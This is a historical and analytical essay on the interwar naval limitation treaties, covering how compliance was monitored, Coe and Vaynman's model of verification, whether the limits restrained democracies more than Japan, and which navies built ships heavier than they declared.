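Governments used ordinary diplomacy to settle smaller doubts. The 1930 treaty allowed replacement within each "category" of ship, which might have let a navy scrap old light cruisers and build heavy ones. The American ambassador wrote to Tokyo on 21 May 1930 that his government read the word to include sub-categories, so a navy could replace light cruisers only with light cruisers. Japan agreed three days later and Britain in June. The US Senate ratified the treaty on the understanding that no secret files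 or agreements modified it.

### The freeze on Pacific bases

The ban on new fortifications reassured governments by making an attack harder, but it provided very little information. The powers agreed to preserve the "status quo" on the listed islands, but they did not have to report what was there or allow inspections. They could repair and replace worn-out weapons, which left some room for argument about what counted as an increase.

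To prepare a campaign in the western Pacific, the United States would first have had to break or end the treaty, and enlarging a base would then have taken more time. Japan therefore had some protection against a sudden attack even if it misjudged American intentions.

The freeze was much less reassuring to the officers responsible for the Philippines. Retired American officers complained publicly that it had crippled the navy's ability to defend the islands. The U.S. Naval Institute history recounts that the navy's professional head, Edward Eberle, responded in 1925 by recommending modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and large cruisers, which would help a fleet cross the ocean without forward bases. Jervis described this security dilemma between the United States and Japan, and the freeze eased it more for Japan than for the United States.

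### Counting ships and weighing them

Battleships were hard to hide because they were huge, they took years to complete, and shipyards usually built them in the open. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) quote a 1932 Admiralty assessment that investigation was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns. American and French officials took much the same view of how visible the ships were. In the earlier calculation about hidden cheating, the lag before detection was therefore short, and the victim would have years to respond before the new ship entered service.

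A ship weighs one ton for every 35 cubic feet of seawater it displaces. The underwater part of a hypothetical cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, with a draught of 18 feet, would fit inside a block of 648,000 cubic feet. If the hull filled 54 per cent of that block, the cruiser would displace almost exactly 10,000 tons.

A spy with a good photograph could estimate a cruiser's length and width. The draught was much harder to interpret, because the treaty limit excluded fuel, which every ship carries at sea. If each extra foot of draught represented roughly 700 tons, a cruiser floating three feet deeper than declared might be about 2,000 tons over the limit, or it might have full fuel tanks. To find out which, an inspector would have to know the shape of the hull, go aboard and check the fuel and stores.

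The Admiralty expected espionage to uncover large excesses in tonnage but accepted that it would miss small ones. The treaties therefore left room for some undetectable cheating, and some navies did build ships heavier than they declared. An excess of 2,000 tons mattered less for a battleship, where it was under 6 per cent of the limit, than for a cruiser, where it was 20 per cent.

### Coe and Vaynman's two requirements

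Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating often also makes the monitored state easier to attack. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to destroy it.

In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can monitor it. They bargain over a dispute in each period. If the first state arms, it pays a cost k, and its effort succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious to everyone. Before then, the other state detects the effort with probability τ. An agreement without inspectors deters cheating if

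δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

As before, δ measures how much a state values future benefits. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had its new weapons, and V is what that state would get if the deal collapsed before then. The left side is the most the arming state can lose by being caught, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

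Suppose δ is 0.9 and the dispute is worth 10 in total. Without a deal, the monitoring state gets 5 and the other state gets 3, so the surplus from a deal, S, is 2. Trying to arm lowers the other state's payoff by 0.1 per period, has a one-in-five chance of success, and would raise its value from 3 to 8 if it succeeds. The condition becomes 0.36 + 1.44τ ≥ 0.8, so the deal works only if the monitoring state has at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting the effort in each period.

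If spies cannot do that well, the states need inspectors, and the monitored state has to worry about what else the inspectors learn. Let A be what conflict is worth to the monitoring state once the other has opened its bases. The deal must then also satisfy

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Each side has to prefer the deal to its best alternative. The monitoring state could exploit what it has learned and attack, while the monitored state could expel the inspectors and start arming. With the same numbers, A cannot be more than about 6.1. Conflict was worth 5 to the monitoring state without inspections, so if they raised that to 7, no deal would be possible even if they detected every violation. (Inspections also change the penalty for cheating, so the required chance of detection would be somewhat higher than 31 per cent.)

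If monitoring never exposed military secrets, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. With perfect monitoring, the victim of cheating would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. In this argument, the main obstacle to a deal is the danger of exposing secrets through monitoring, rather than the cheating that realists usually emphasize.

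The institutionalist argument fits warships well because governments could count them without inspectors. It fits armies and air forces less well, since France could quickly call up trained conscripts and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Allied supervisors managed to check German disarmament after 1919, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse them.

Britain refused inspection because the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had become. The British also worried about what France would learn. France was not their likely enemy, but Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and evidence that Britain was poorly prepared would have made the promise less believable. American officials had similar objections, partly because Japanese inspectors might learn too much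 about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman's theory better explains why naval limits were possible than when governments agreed to them. In their model, states reach an agreement if and only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and does not endanger the monitored state. The United States, Britain and Japan could see one another's cruisers about as well in 1927, when they failed to agree at Geneva, as in 1930, when they succeeded. At Geneva, they disagreed about how many cruisers each needed and what guns the cruisers should carry. The model leaves little room for such a dispute because Coe and Vaynman assume that each side knows everything about the other except whether it is secretly arming.

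### Whether rivals became less afraid

Between 1922 and 1930, Britain and the United States had agreed limits on the size of their battleship fleets but not on the number of their cruisers. They quarreled bitterly over cruisers and had much less trouble over battleships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, each delegation at Geneva misjudged what the others would do, and the senior American diplomat lost his temper in public. Institutionalists would expect such misunderstandings where governments have few agreed rules.

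The dispute that did occur over battleships also fits this explanation. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, notes that Britain protested against American modernisation of older battleships. The treaty allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines but barred most changes to side armour and main guns. Such work was much harder to check from outside than the number of ships.

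The ban on new battleships weakens the comparison because it encouraged navies to build cruisers. Hoffman writes that the failure to limit the number of smaller warships in 1922 led to an immediate race to build them. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. The treaty may therefore have contributed to the cruiser rivalry that later conferences had to settle.

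Anglo-American relations had recovered by 1930, but the treaties' information rules probably contributed little to the recovery. Both countries had new leaders, the American cruiser act had given the United States something to trade, and the stock-market crash had made savings more attractive. At the London conference, the British were also reading American and Japanese diplomatic messages. The Americans had enjoyed a similar advantage in 1921, but their secretary of state, Henry Stimson, had stopped American codebreaking in 1929.

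Japanese planning offers less evidence of reassurance. Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in 1922 and encouraged the treaty faction, but he died the following year. Katō Kanji, who had sworn that "war with America starts today" when Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, then tried to take control of naval policy. In 1923 Japan revised its national defence policy and named the United States as its chief likely enemy.

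Military staffs plan for wars their governments hope to avoid, so this does not mean that Japan had decided to attack. The US Navy had its own plan for a war with Japan, War Plan Orange. But if the treaty had greatly reduced Japanese fears, Japan's navy should have become less attached to a 70 per cent ratio, and it was still demanding that ratio in 1927 and 1930. American behaviour did not reassure Japan either. Just before the Geneva conference, Admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth" if it refused a 60 per cent ratio in smaller ships.

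The treaties seem to have reassured finance ministers and diplomats more than admirals. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the London compromise in 1930 because he thought failure would damage international stability and start a naval race Japan could not win. Admiral Katō Kanji opposed the compromise even though he had much the same information about the American fleet.

### Treaty effects and a calm decade

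The treaties were only partly responsible for the sharp fall in naval spending after the war. Hoffman reports that American naval spending dropped to one-sixth of its 1918 level after the Washington conference and stayed near there until 1934. The comparison exaggerates the change because 1918 was a war year. Before the conference met, Congress had also rejected Wilson's 1919 programme, slowed the 1916 one and cut the money for crews. The British cabinet had decided in August 1919 to stop ship construction. Hoffman concludes that the treaties reflected the public mood in the United States rather than causing it.

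Japan offers stronger evidence that the Washington treaty affected naval spending. Its naval budget had risen more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921 and was still growing when Hughes made his offer. It then began to fall, whereas American and British budgets were already falling. But Katō Tomosaburō doubted that Japan could afford its full programme. The treaty probably brought forward cuts that Japan would eventually have had to make, and made them easier to defend because other navies were scrapping ships too. In 1930–31, when the government was both enforcing the London limits and cutting its budget in the Depression, Japanese naval building fell to its lowest level since the war.

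Some specific results are easier to credit to the treaties. They ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance, set common deadlines for scrapping, froze the island bases and kept the United States and Japan from starting any new battleships until the limits expired. Governments might have cut their budgets in a calm decade without an agreement, but it is hard to see why they would have destroyed half-built battleships on a shared timetable.

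Winston Churchill thought treaty limits were welcome but unnecessary, because good sense and economic circumstances would restrain navies anyway. The early 1930s are a useful test of both that view and the institutionalist one. Economic circumstances did not restrain navies for long, since governments came to see warship orders as a way out of the Depression. Governments also exchanged more information about ships after 1930 than they had in the 1920s, yet relations with Japan grew worse. The other powers could learn from the notices what Japan was building, but its seizure of Manchuria had given them a new reason to worry about how it would use those ships. The most detailed rules came in 1936, when the United States, Britain and France exchanged their building plans without Japan, whose plans the Americans and British most needed to know.

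## Whether treaty limits restrained democracies more than their rivals

Knowing what Japan was building could help the United States only if Congress was willing to pay for ships in reply. Many realists think the treaties themselves made Congress less willing. They argue that an arms limit holds back a democracy more than an authoritarian rival, even when both sign the same text. The argument has four premises:

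1. A treaty calms voters, who come to think the danger has passed.
2. Legislatures save money by building less than the treaty allows.
3. Leaders who have taken credit for a treaty are slow to admit that it is failing, so they rearm late.
4. Authoritarian rulers face no such pressures, so they build everything the treaty allows, or more.

Even if this account of the 1930s is accurate, the treaties may have done no harm. If Congress would have refused the money anyway, the treaties were not the reason the United States fell behind.

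### From the Sprouts to Dodge

Military and naval officers objected to the Washington treaties from the beginning, arguing that a fleet's size should depend on the threats it faces rather than on a fixed number. Harold and Margaret Sprout made a scholarly version of this argument in 1940, in the first serious history of the conference. As Ernest May recounts in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the Sprouts thought the conference had prevented an arms race but had also encouraged illusions that the democracies were slow to give up. They argued for stricter treaties, in which governments would settle the details, police compliance and rely on goodwill as little as possible.

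In *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), Robert Gordon Kaufman studied the Washington and London conferences as the first extended American attempt to limit arms. May cites the book as one of the Cold War warnings against relying on public opinion to restrain the Soviet side.

John Maurer's criticism is mostly about the 1930s. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer write that the arms control regime set up at Washington kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough. Costlow quotes a fuller version of the argument, in which Maurer says that British and American leaders made "a serious strategic blunder" by trying to preserve the system when they should have treated its collapse as a warning. Maurer also admires the bargain of 1922, which is consistent with this view.

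In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Michaela Dodge (2026) extends the argument to a century of treaties. Dodge argues that democracies try to keep agreements while autocracies often do not, and that elected leaders have a stake in existing treaties from the day they take office because no government wants to tell voters they have become less safe. Dodge's interwar example is Thomas Phillips, an Admiralty planner who had helped negotiate the 1935 agreement with Germany. When questions arose about the true size of a new German battleship, Phillips answered that Britain's main safeguard was the signatories' good faith. Dodge thinks his part in the negotiations probably inclined him to play down the problem. That is plausible, but the Admiralty also had no reliable way to judge a foreign ship's weight from outside.

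According to Dodge, the pattern continued after the Cold War. The State Department declared Russia in violation of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014, but the United States did not withdraw until 2019. Dodge also points out that the United States has kept to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty since the 1990s even though the Senate rejected it. The test ban is an awkward example because American governments that stopped testing without a ratified treaty probably had their own reasons for doing so, and the same may be true of Congress and battleships.

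Dodge's account of public feeling is not entirely consistent either. It quotes Winston Churchill's 1932 remark that disarmament talks had "intensified the suspicions and the anxieties of the nations", because they drew leaders' attention to technical comparisons they would otherwise never have heard of. If the talks made everyone more anxious, they are unlikely to have lulled them. The talks may have alarmed the ministers and admirals who took part while reassuring voters, but then it matters a great deal which group decided how many ships to build.

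Dodge accepts continued negotiation but recommends attaching a team of critics to every American delegation, celebrating treaties less, and having Congress demand in advance that the administration explain how it would respond to violations. Without such changes, Dodge thinks the United States would be better off with no treaties.

### What the three navies built

A treaty limit can reduce a fleet directly, by preventing a navy from building more than the limit, or indirectly, by encouraging a government to build less than the limit allows. Suppose a country would have built 100,000 tons of ships without a treaty, but signs a limit of 80,000 and builds 60,000. The treaty has reduced its fleet by 40,000 tons, half directly and half indirectly. Another country with the same limit might have built 60,000 tons even without a treaty, in which case the treaty has had no effect on its fleet. Both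 countries build 75 per cent of what they are allowed, so underbuilding alone does not show which of them the United States resembled.

Aircraft carriers are the best class of ship to examine because each country's limit stayed the same from 1922 to 1936 and navies were free to build new carriers, but not new battleships. The figures for 1936 come from Hoffman.

| Aircraft carriers in 1936 | United States | Japan |
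|---|---:|---:|
| Treaty limit (tons) | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Fleet (tons) | under 85,000 | 79,000 |
| Share of limit | under 63% | 98% |

The treaty allowed the United States 54,000 more tons of carriers than Japan, but the United States had used very little of that lead. This fits the premise that democracies underbuild and their rivals do not. But the United States could have added more than 50,000 tons of carriers without breaking any rule, so if the limit was holding back anyone, it was Japan.

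Hoffman reports that the US Navy regularly sought enough money to build carriers up to the treaty limit and that Congress routinely refused, although the admirals ranked carriers last among their requests and battleship modernisation first. The United States even gained two carriers because of the treaty, which allowed the navy to convert the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* instead of scrapping them as the treaty would otherwise have required.

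No treaty limited the number of cruisers a navy could build until 1930, so limits on numbers do not explain why the United States fell behind Japan in modern cruisers during the 1920s. Britain, also a democracy and bound by the same treaty, was well ahead of the United States in heavy cruisers by 1927. Unlike the United States, Britain had long trade routes to protect, and this difference seems to have mattered more than their shared form of government.

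| | 1922–30 | 1930–36 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 155,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction by 1927; 15 more heavy cruisers and a carrier authorised in 1929 | No construction money in 1932 or 1933; some ships from economic recovery funds in 1933; authority to build to the treaty limits in 1934 |
| Britain | About a dozen heavy cruisers, with Australia, by 1927 | Stated requirement cut from 70 cruisers to 50 in 1930; rearmament under way by 1936 |
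| Japan | 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, and 72 postwar destroyers, by 1927 | Lowest building since the war in 1930–31; carriers close to the limit by 1936 |

By Hoffman's count, Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines between 1923 and 1932, fewer than the treaties allowed. (The two cruiser acts alone approved 23 ships, so the count presumably leaves out some that Congress never paid for.) President Hoover requested no new ships. By the time the treaties expired, Japan had more cruisers than the United States and as many carriers. It had fewer battleships, destroyers and submarines, but more of its destroyers and submarines were modern.

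The United States therefore did underbuild, and Japan did so much less. What remains uncertain is whether the treaties caused the difference.

### The Ten Year Rule, gold and the Depression

In 1919 the British government introduced the Ten Year Rule, telling its armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Costlow explains that ministers renewed the rule annually, so the ten years kept starting again. By 1928 the navy was preparing for a war no earlier than 1938.

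The Ten Year Rule came more than two years before the Washington treaty and also covered the army and air force, which no treaty limited. It therefore explains much of Britain's restraint in military spending independently of naval limits. The treaty may have made the rule easier to renew, since ministers could point out that Japan had accepted a smaller fleet. But the cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, as ministers grew more worried about war, while the naval treaties were still in force. Even then, it warned the services that the economic crisis left little room for higher spending.

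Joseph Maiolo, in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order in the 1920s and 1930s?*, considers the gold standard a more important check on arms in the 1920s than the League of Nations. Governments on the gold standard promised to exchange their money for a fixed amount of gold. A government that borrowed heavily to build warships risked losing its gold, so membership encouraged balanced budgets. Britain returned to gold in 1925. Japan stayed off it until January 1930, just before its slump in naval building.

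The dates fit Maiolo's explanation, but the London limits and the Depression affected Japan at almost the same time. Nobody can tell from Japan's budget how much each contributed. The gold standard also explains little about the United States, which stayed on it throughout the First World War and still began the largest naval programme in its history.

The Depression explains more of what happened in Washington. At Hoover's request, Congress cut funding for naval construction in 1931, and it provided none in the next two years. Yet the Depression also led governments to order arms to create jobs. According to League of Nations figures that Maiolo cites, world military spending tripled between 1933 and 1936, while the naval treaties were still in force.

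Congress was reluctant to pay for ships even before the treaty of 1922. It rejected Wilson's 1919 programme, although the House did pass a large naval bill in April 1921. It is therefore hard to argue that the treaty caused this reluctance.

The United States also seems to have neglected defenses that the treaties did not limit. The freeze on Pacific bases exempted Hawaii, the most important American base in the ocean, but according to Hoffman, the United States appropriated almost nothing to fortify it. No treaty limited the American army or its aircraft either. To show how complacent Americans were, Dodge quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who complained that Germany's rearmament and conquests from 1933 to 1939 did not lead the administration or Congress to take any important measures to arm. But if Americans neglected forts and soldiers as well as ships, they probably had a general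 dislike of military spending that did not depend on naval treaties. A realist could reply that complacency about ships spread to other defenses, but this would not explain why Congress was already cutting spending in 1919.

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, later defended his treaty in his memoirs. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he wrote that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented the building of warships, and that the treaty had not. Stimson was not a neutral witness, but Congress did stop funding ships that the treaty allowed, as he said.

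### How the next conference affected building

The best evidence for the realist argument comes more from treaties that governments expected to sign than from those already in force. Costlow reports that Congress hesitated to fund new ships because a later agreement might limit or scrap them. Similarly, according to a study Costlow quotes, the British Admiralty thought it inadvisable to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians hoped for further reductions.

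The prospect of another conference led the Japanese navy to ask to speed up its building, while in the United States it had the opposite effect. American legislators worried about taxes saw a ship that might soon be scrapped as a waste of money, but Japanese admirals saw it as a claim to a higher limit. Both responses were sensible given the same expectation, so the prospect of arms control could favour one side without anyone being naive.

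Events after the failure of the Geneva conference also support the realists. Congress authorised more heavy cruisers, but in London the United States gave up five of the 23 it had planned. If Congress would have funded all 23, the London treaty reduced the American fleet by about 50,000 tons. This is probably the clearest direct loss in the American record after 1922, but 50,000 tons is an upper limit because Congress was about to stop funding new construction altogether.

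### What would have happened without the treaties

Critics of the treaties need to show that, without them, Congress and Parliament would have paid for more ships and Japan would not have cancelled the gain by building more as well. Defenders need to show that, without the treaties, the democracies would have spent about as little on their navies and Japan would have built at least as much as it did.

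The next table gives a rough estimate of Japan's fleet of capital ships as a percentage of the American fleet if various shares of the battleships unfinished in 1921 had been completed. It uses the tonnages in Hughes's opening proposal, starting with the modern ships he wanted each country to keep and adding those shares of the new ones he wanted to scrap. The treaty set the percentage at 60.

| | Japan finishes half its new ships | Japan finishes all of them |
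|---|---:|---:|
| United States finishes none | 89% | 118% |
| United States finishes half | 55% | 73% |
| United States finishes all | 40% | 53% |

If Japan had finished all its new tonnage, the United States would have needed to complete about 78 per cent of its own to do as well as it did under the treaty, or about 39 per cent if Japan had finished half. Hoffman estimates that Japan would have had 55 per cent of American strength without a treaty and considers the difference from the treaty's 60 per cent insignificant. But the treaty's effect depends on how much construction Congress would have funded. The United States gave up a large lead if Congress would have funded generously, but avoided losing its lead altogether if Congress would have funded little.

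The realist argument fails if Congress would not have paid for the ships in any case. Underbuilding would still have been a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but the United States would have made it without the treaties. Dodge comes close to conceding this, writing that the agreements made it easier for democracies to justify the disarmament "that they wanted to pursue anyway". If so, the treaties may have changed how governments defended disarmament more than they changed the size of the fleets.

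The treaties may have delayed rearmament by a few years once the danger had become clear, by giving governments a ready justification for continuing their existing policies. This weaker claim is roughly Maurer's position, and it is much more plausible than the claim that the treaties disarmed the democracies from the beginning.

The timing of American rearmament does not fit very well with the claim that treaty limits restrained democracies more than their rivals. Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice and almost three years before the limits expired. The act authorised a fleet of treaty size, so supporters of a larger navy were using the limits as a target. A target can also hold down ambition, and the navy was in no hurry to reach this one. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders met Japan's walkout in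 1936 calmly because they were confident they could outbuild Japan, not because they trusted treaties that were about to lapse.

Maiolo argues that Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union all armed early enough and with sufficient resources. His evidence is mainly about whole economies, so it does not settle whether the US Navy should have had more cruisers in 1935. He also argues, more relevantly here, that communist, fascist and militarist regimes found it much easier than liberal ones to reorganise their economies for war in peacetime. If so, democracies would have been slower to arm than their rivals even without treaties, and a critic who blames the treaties has to show that they widened the gap.

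Britain before the First World War shows that democracies are not always reluctant to build warships. As Dodge recounts, the British government was under pressure to save money for social programmes and tried to reach a naval understanding with Germany. But it would not accept reductions that would have left it with 21 modern battleships to Germany's 20, and it kept building. British voters and ministers knew there was a hostile fleet across the North Sea. American voters in 1922 faced no comparable danger, and they would have known this without a treaty.

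### Japan under party and military-dominated governments

The United States and Japan differed in wealth, geography and ambitions as well as in form of government, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of democracy. Comparing Japan in the 1920s with Japan in the mid-1930s removes some of these other differences. The same limits on Japanese battleships and carriers applied from 1922 to 1936, but party politicians led most governments in the 1920s and the armed forces dominated the governments of the mid-1930s.

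Before the Washington conference, Japan's party government was no more restrained than other governments. Fanning describes how Prime Minister Hara steered an ambitious naval programme through the Diet. The National Interest recounts that his successor, Takahashi Korekiyo, welcomed the treaty because it let him move money from the armed forces to education and public works, and that he told the Diet Japan could now "have a little surplus for the future". Takahashi used the treaty to save money, as realists expect democracies to do.

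Japan overtook the United States in modern cruisers while party politicians were in office, so they did not always hold the navy back. However, the 1930–31 slump in warship building also happened under a party prime minister, Hamaguchi.

The later governments also kept the battleship holiday, so in that class the treaty restrained both kinds of government equally. However, Hamaguchi found the limits useful because they helped him refuse the navy's demands, while his successors intended to build a fleet that the limits did not allow. By 1936 Japan had almost filled its carrier allowance and had announced that it would leave the treaty.

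Even in the mid-1930s, Japan's armed forces had opponents inside the government. Takahashi, the finance minister, said he would keep resisting higher naval spending even if Japan rejected the treaty limits. Rebel soldiers murdered him on 26 February 1936. For most of the treaty's life, then, Japan's government faced domestic pressure to save money, contrary to the premise that authoritarian governments do not. That pressure disappeared only gradually, partly because soldiers and nationalists killed people who disagreed with them.

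The Depression and the conquest of Manchuria came at about the same time as the change of government, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of that change. Still, it suggests a better version of the realist argument. Maurer writes in The National Interest that a common liberal outlook and public dislike of arms spending brought all three governments to the table in 1921. The limits were then roughly as popular with Japan's civilian leaders as with America's. They came to restrain the democracies more than Japan later, when the politicians who wanted them lost power in Japan but not in the other two countries.

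### Whether democracies keep agreements better

Political scientists have tested the reliability of democracies mostly by studying military alliances, because alliances are numerous and wars show which allies keep their word. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examined alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944 and found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their commitments. States whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed were more likely to break theirs.

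Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies a year later, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They argued that democratic majorities change and that a new majority may not want to honour an old promise. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to join wars to help their allies.

Leeds's result helps Dodge's case, since a state that keeps its promises is more tightly bound by them. But neither finding transfers easily to naval limits. An ally keeps its promise by going to war, which takes lives and money, while a party to a naval treaty keeps its promise by not building ships, which saves money. Voters who dislike military spending might therefore make a country a poor ally but very good at observing tonnage limits. The studies also measure only whether states kept their promises, whereas the realist argument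 is mostly about underbuilding, which means building less than a treaty allows.

A later study matches the Japanese case more closely. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined what happened to alliances between 1919 and 1989 when a new leader came to power with the support of different groups in society. Such a change made non-democracies more likely to violate their alliances but had little effect in democracies. The parallel is only partial, because Japan ended its naval treaty lawfully. But the study gives a government negotiating with an undemocratic rival good reason to ask which groups keep the current leaders in power and what those leaders' opponents would do with the treaty.

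## Who broke the limits and what followed

Histories of the naval treaties often use the word cheating for four quite different acts:

- A navy exceeds a limit that still binds it, as Italy did when it built cruisers well above 10,000 tons.
- A navy uses a loophole. The 1922 treaty counted only aircraft carriers of more than 10,000 tons, so in 1929 Japan began a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*. The 1930 treaty closed the gap by counting carriers of any size.
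- A government gives lawful notice that it is leaving, as Japan did in December 1934.
- A navy builds a forbidden ship after the limits have expired. Japan began the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after it stopped being bound.

A state breaks a treaty only if it exceeds a limit that is still in force. If it gives lawful notice of withdrawal and builds past the limit after the treaty ends, that is evidence of how long the agreement lasted rather than of whether the parties complied with it.

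### The known cases

The table gives standard displacement, the treaty measure that leaves out fuel. Most of the actual weights are approximate, because ships gained weight in refits and because sources mix British and metric tons.

| Ships | Declared tons | Actual tons | Limits that applied | Type of act | Who knew |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, finished 1927 | 33,000 | about 36,000 | 1922 treaty | Disputable use of an allowance | The US Navy noted the extra weight openly |
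| Japanese heavy cruisers, *Myōkō* and *Takao* classes, begun 1924–28 | about 10,000 | 11,000 or more | 1922 treaty, then also 1930 totals | Excess | Japan; foreign navies could only guess |
| Japanese *Mogami* class, begun 1931–34 | 8,500 | about 11,000 after strengthening | 1930 treaty | Excess, and a loophole on guns | Japan; British constructors doubted the figure |
| Italian *Zara* class cruisers, begun 1929–31 | 10,000 | about 11,500 | 1922 treaty | Excess | Italy; Britain by 1936 |
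| Italian battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, begun 1934 | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 1922 treaty | Excess | Italy; no government challenged it publicly |
| German *Deutschland* class, begun 1929–32 | 10,000 | about 10,600 to 12,300 | Treaty of Versailles | Excess | Germany |
| German cruiser *Admiral Hipper*, begun 1935 | 10,000 | 14,475 | Agreements with Britain, 1935 and 1937 | Excess and false declaration | Germany; American intelligence still listed 10,000 in 1942 |
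| German battleship *Bismarck*, begun 1936 | 35,000 | 41,700 | Agreements with Britain, 1935 and 1937 | Excess and false declaration | Germany; Britain accepted the true scale only in 1942 |
| Japanese *Yamato* class, begun 1937 | none | about 64,000 | None | Building after expiry | Japan, which kept the size secret |

The American carriers are the hardest case to classify. The treaty limited the US Navy's two conversions to 33,000 tons each, and the navy added the 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for extra protection on existing ships. This was a generous reading, since the carriers were still under construction. But the navy did this openly, so another government could have objected.

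American designers were more cautious with cruisers. Their first heavy cruisers under the treaty, the *Pensacola* class, came out about 900 tons below the limit. Some overruns were unintended. Britain designed the battleship *King George V* to the same 35,000-ton limit as the *Bismarck*. It came out at nearly 37,000 tons, by which time the treaty parties had raised the limit. Designers could therefore miss by about 5 per cent without deceit, but the *Bismarck* was 19 per cent over its declared weight and the *Admiral Hipper* 45 per cent.

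### What Japan exceeded and what it did not

Dodge claims that Japan and Germany built significantly more tonnage than the Washington agreements permitted, but Germany never belonged to the Washington system and so could not have broken its limits. Germany's limits came from Versailles and later from its agreements with Britain, as Dodge's own chapter on German violations shows. The claim also omits Italy, which signed in 1922 and whose two battleships were probably the largest breach of the 35,000-ton limit while the treaty was in force.

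Dodge is partly right about Japan. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers. Japan's twelve ships, eight declared at 10,000 tons and four older ones at 7,100, used up this allowance exactly, so any excess weight put Japan over the limit. If the larger ships really displaced about 11,000 tons and the smaller ones about 8,000, the true total was roughly 120,000 tons, 11 per cent above the limit. That would have raised Japan from 60 per cent of the American allowance to about 67, close to the 70 per cent its admirals had always wanted.

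Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers exploited a treaty loophole and also exceeded their declared weight. Japan had no heavy cruiser tonnage left, but the treaty classed a cruiser as light if its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches. Japan legally gave each ship fifteen 6.1-inch guns on mountings that could be adapted for 8-inch guns, then made the change after the treaty had expired. The declared weight of 8,500 tons was false, although some of the final excess came from repairs. After a typhoon in 1935 exposed weak hulls and poor stability in several Japanese warships that carried too much for their size, the navy had to add weight to make them safe. Two of the four *Mogami* ships also entered service only in 1937, when the limits no longer applied.

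Japan also broke some limits on larger ships. Between 1934 and 1936 it rebuilt the battleships *Nagato* and *Mutsu* to about 39,000 tons, more than 5,000 above their original rating, although the treaty allowed an increase of only 3,000. The carrier *Kaga* weighed about 38,000 tons after its rebuilding, above the 33,000-ton limit for even the largest carriers.

But Japan kept the limits that mattered most to the bargain of 1922. It stayed within the permitted number of battleships and began no new ones until the treaty had expired. It also seems to have kept the freeze on Pacific bases. American officers suspected for years that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands it held under mandate, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found nothing in Japanese records to support this. The suspicion still helped convince Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

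American officers thus worried much more about the bases, where Japan was apparently complying, than about the cruisers, which broke the limits. According to the same study, naval attachés rarely complained of lacking information, except about these islands, which no naval observer could visit. Japan's refusal to allow visits created more distrust than its cheating, which was inside ships that foreigners could photograph.

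### How overweight ships escaped notice

Germany declared the *Admiral Hipper* to Britain in November 1935 under the new naval agreement. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* (2025) gives the declared figures as 10,000 tons, a waterline length of 195 metres, a width of 21.3 metres and a mean draught of 4.7 metres. Navypedia's *Admiral Hipper heavy cruisers (1939)* gives the finished ship almost exactly the same length and the same width, but a mean draught of 5.8 metres and a standard displacement of 14,050 tons, slightly below the figure in the table.

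So the dimensions that an observer could check from a photograph were true, and only the draught, which is measured below the waterline, was false. On a hull of that size, an extra 1.1 metres of draught adds roughly 3,000 tons, which was most of the hidden weight. A foreign officer who noticed the ship floating too deep might have thought it was carrying a heavy load of fuel.

The deception lasted well into the war. In July 1942 the recognition sheet *Admiral Hipper* (1942), from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, still listed 10,000 tons and a draught of 15 feet 5 inches, which is the German figure of 4.7 metres converted into feet. A declaration can make intelligence worse if analysts copy it instead of testing it.

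Different ways of measuring ships caused more confusion. In March 1929 a member of parliament asked what the 10,000 tons of Germany's new armoured ships would be under the measure used at the time of the Treaty of Versailles. According to Hansard (1929), the government replied that it could not estimate the difference because Germany had not published how much fuel the ships would carry.

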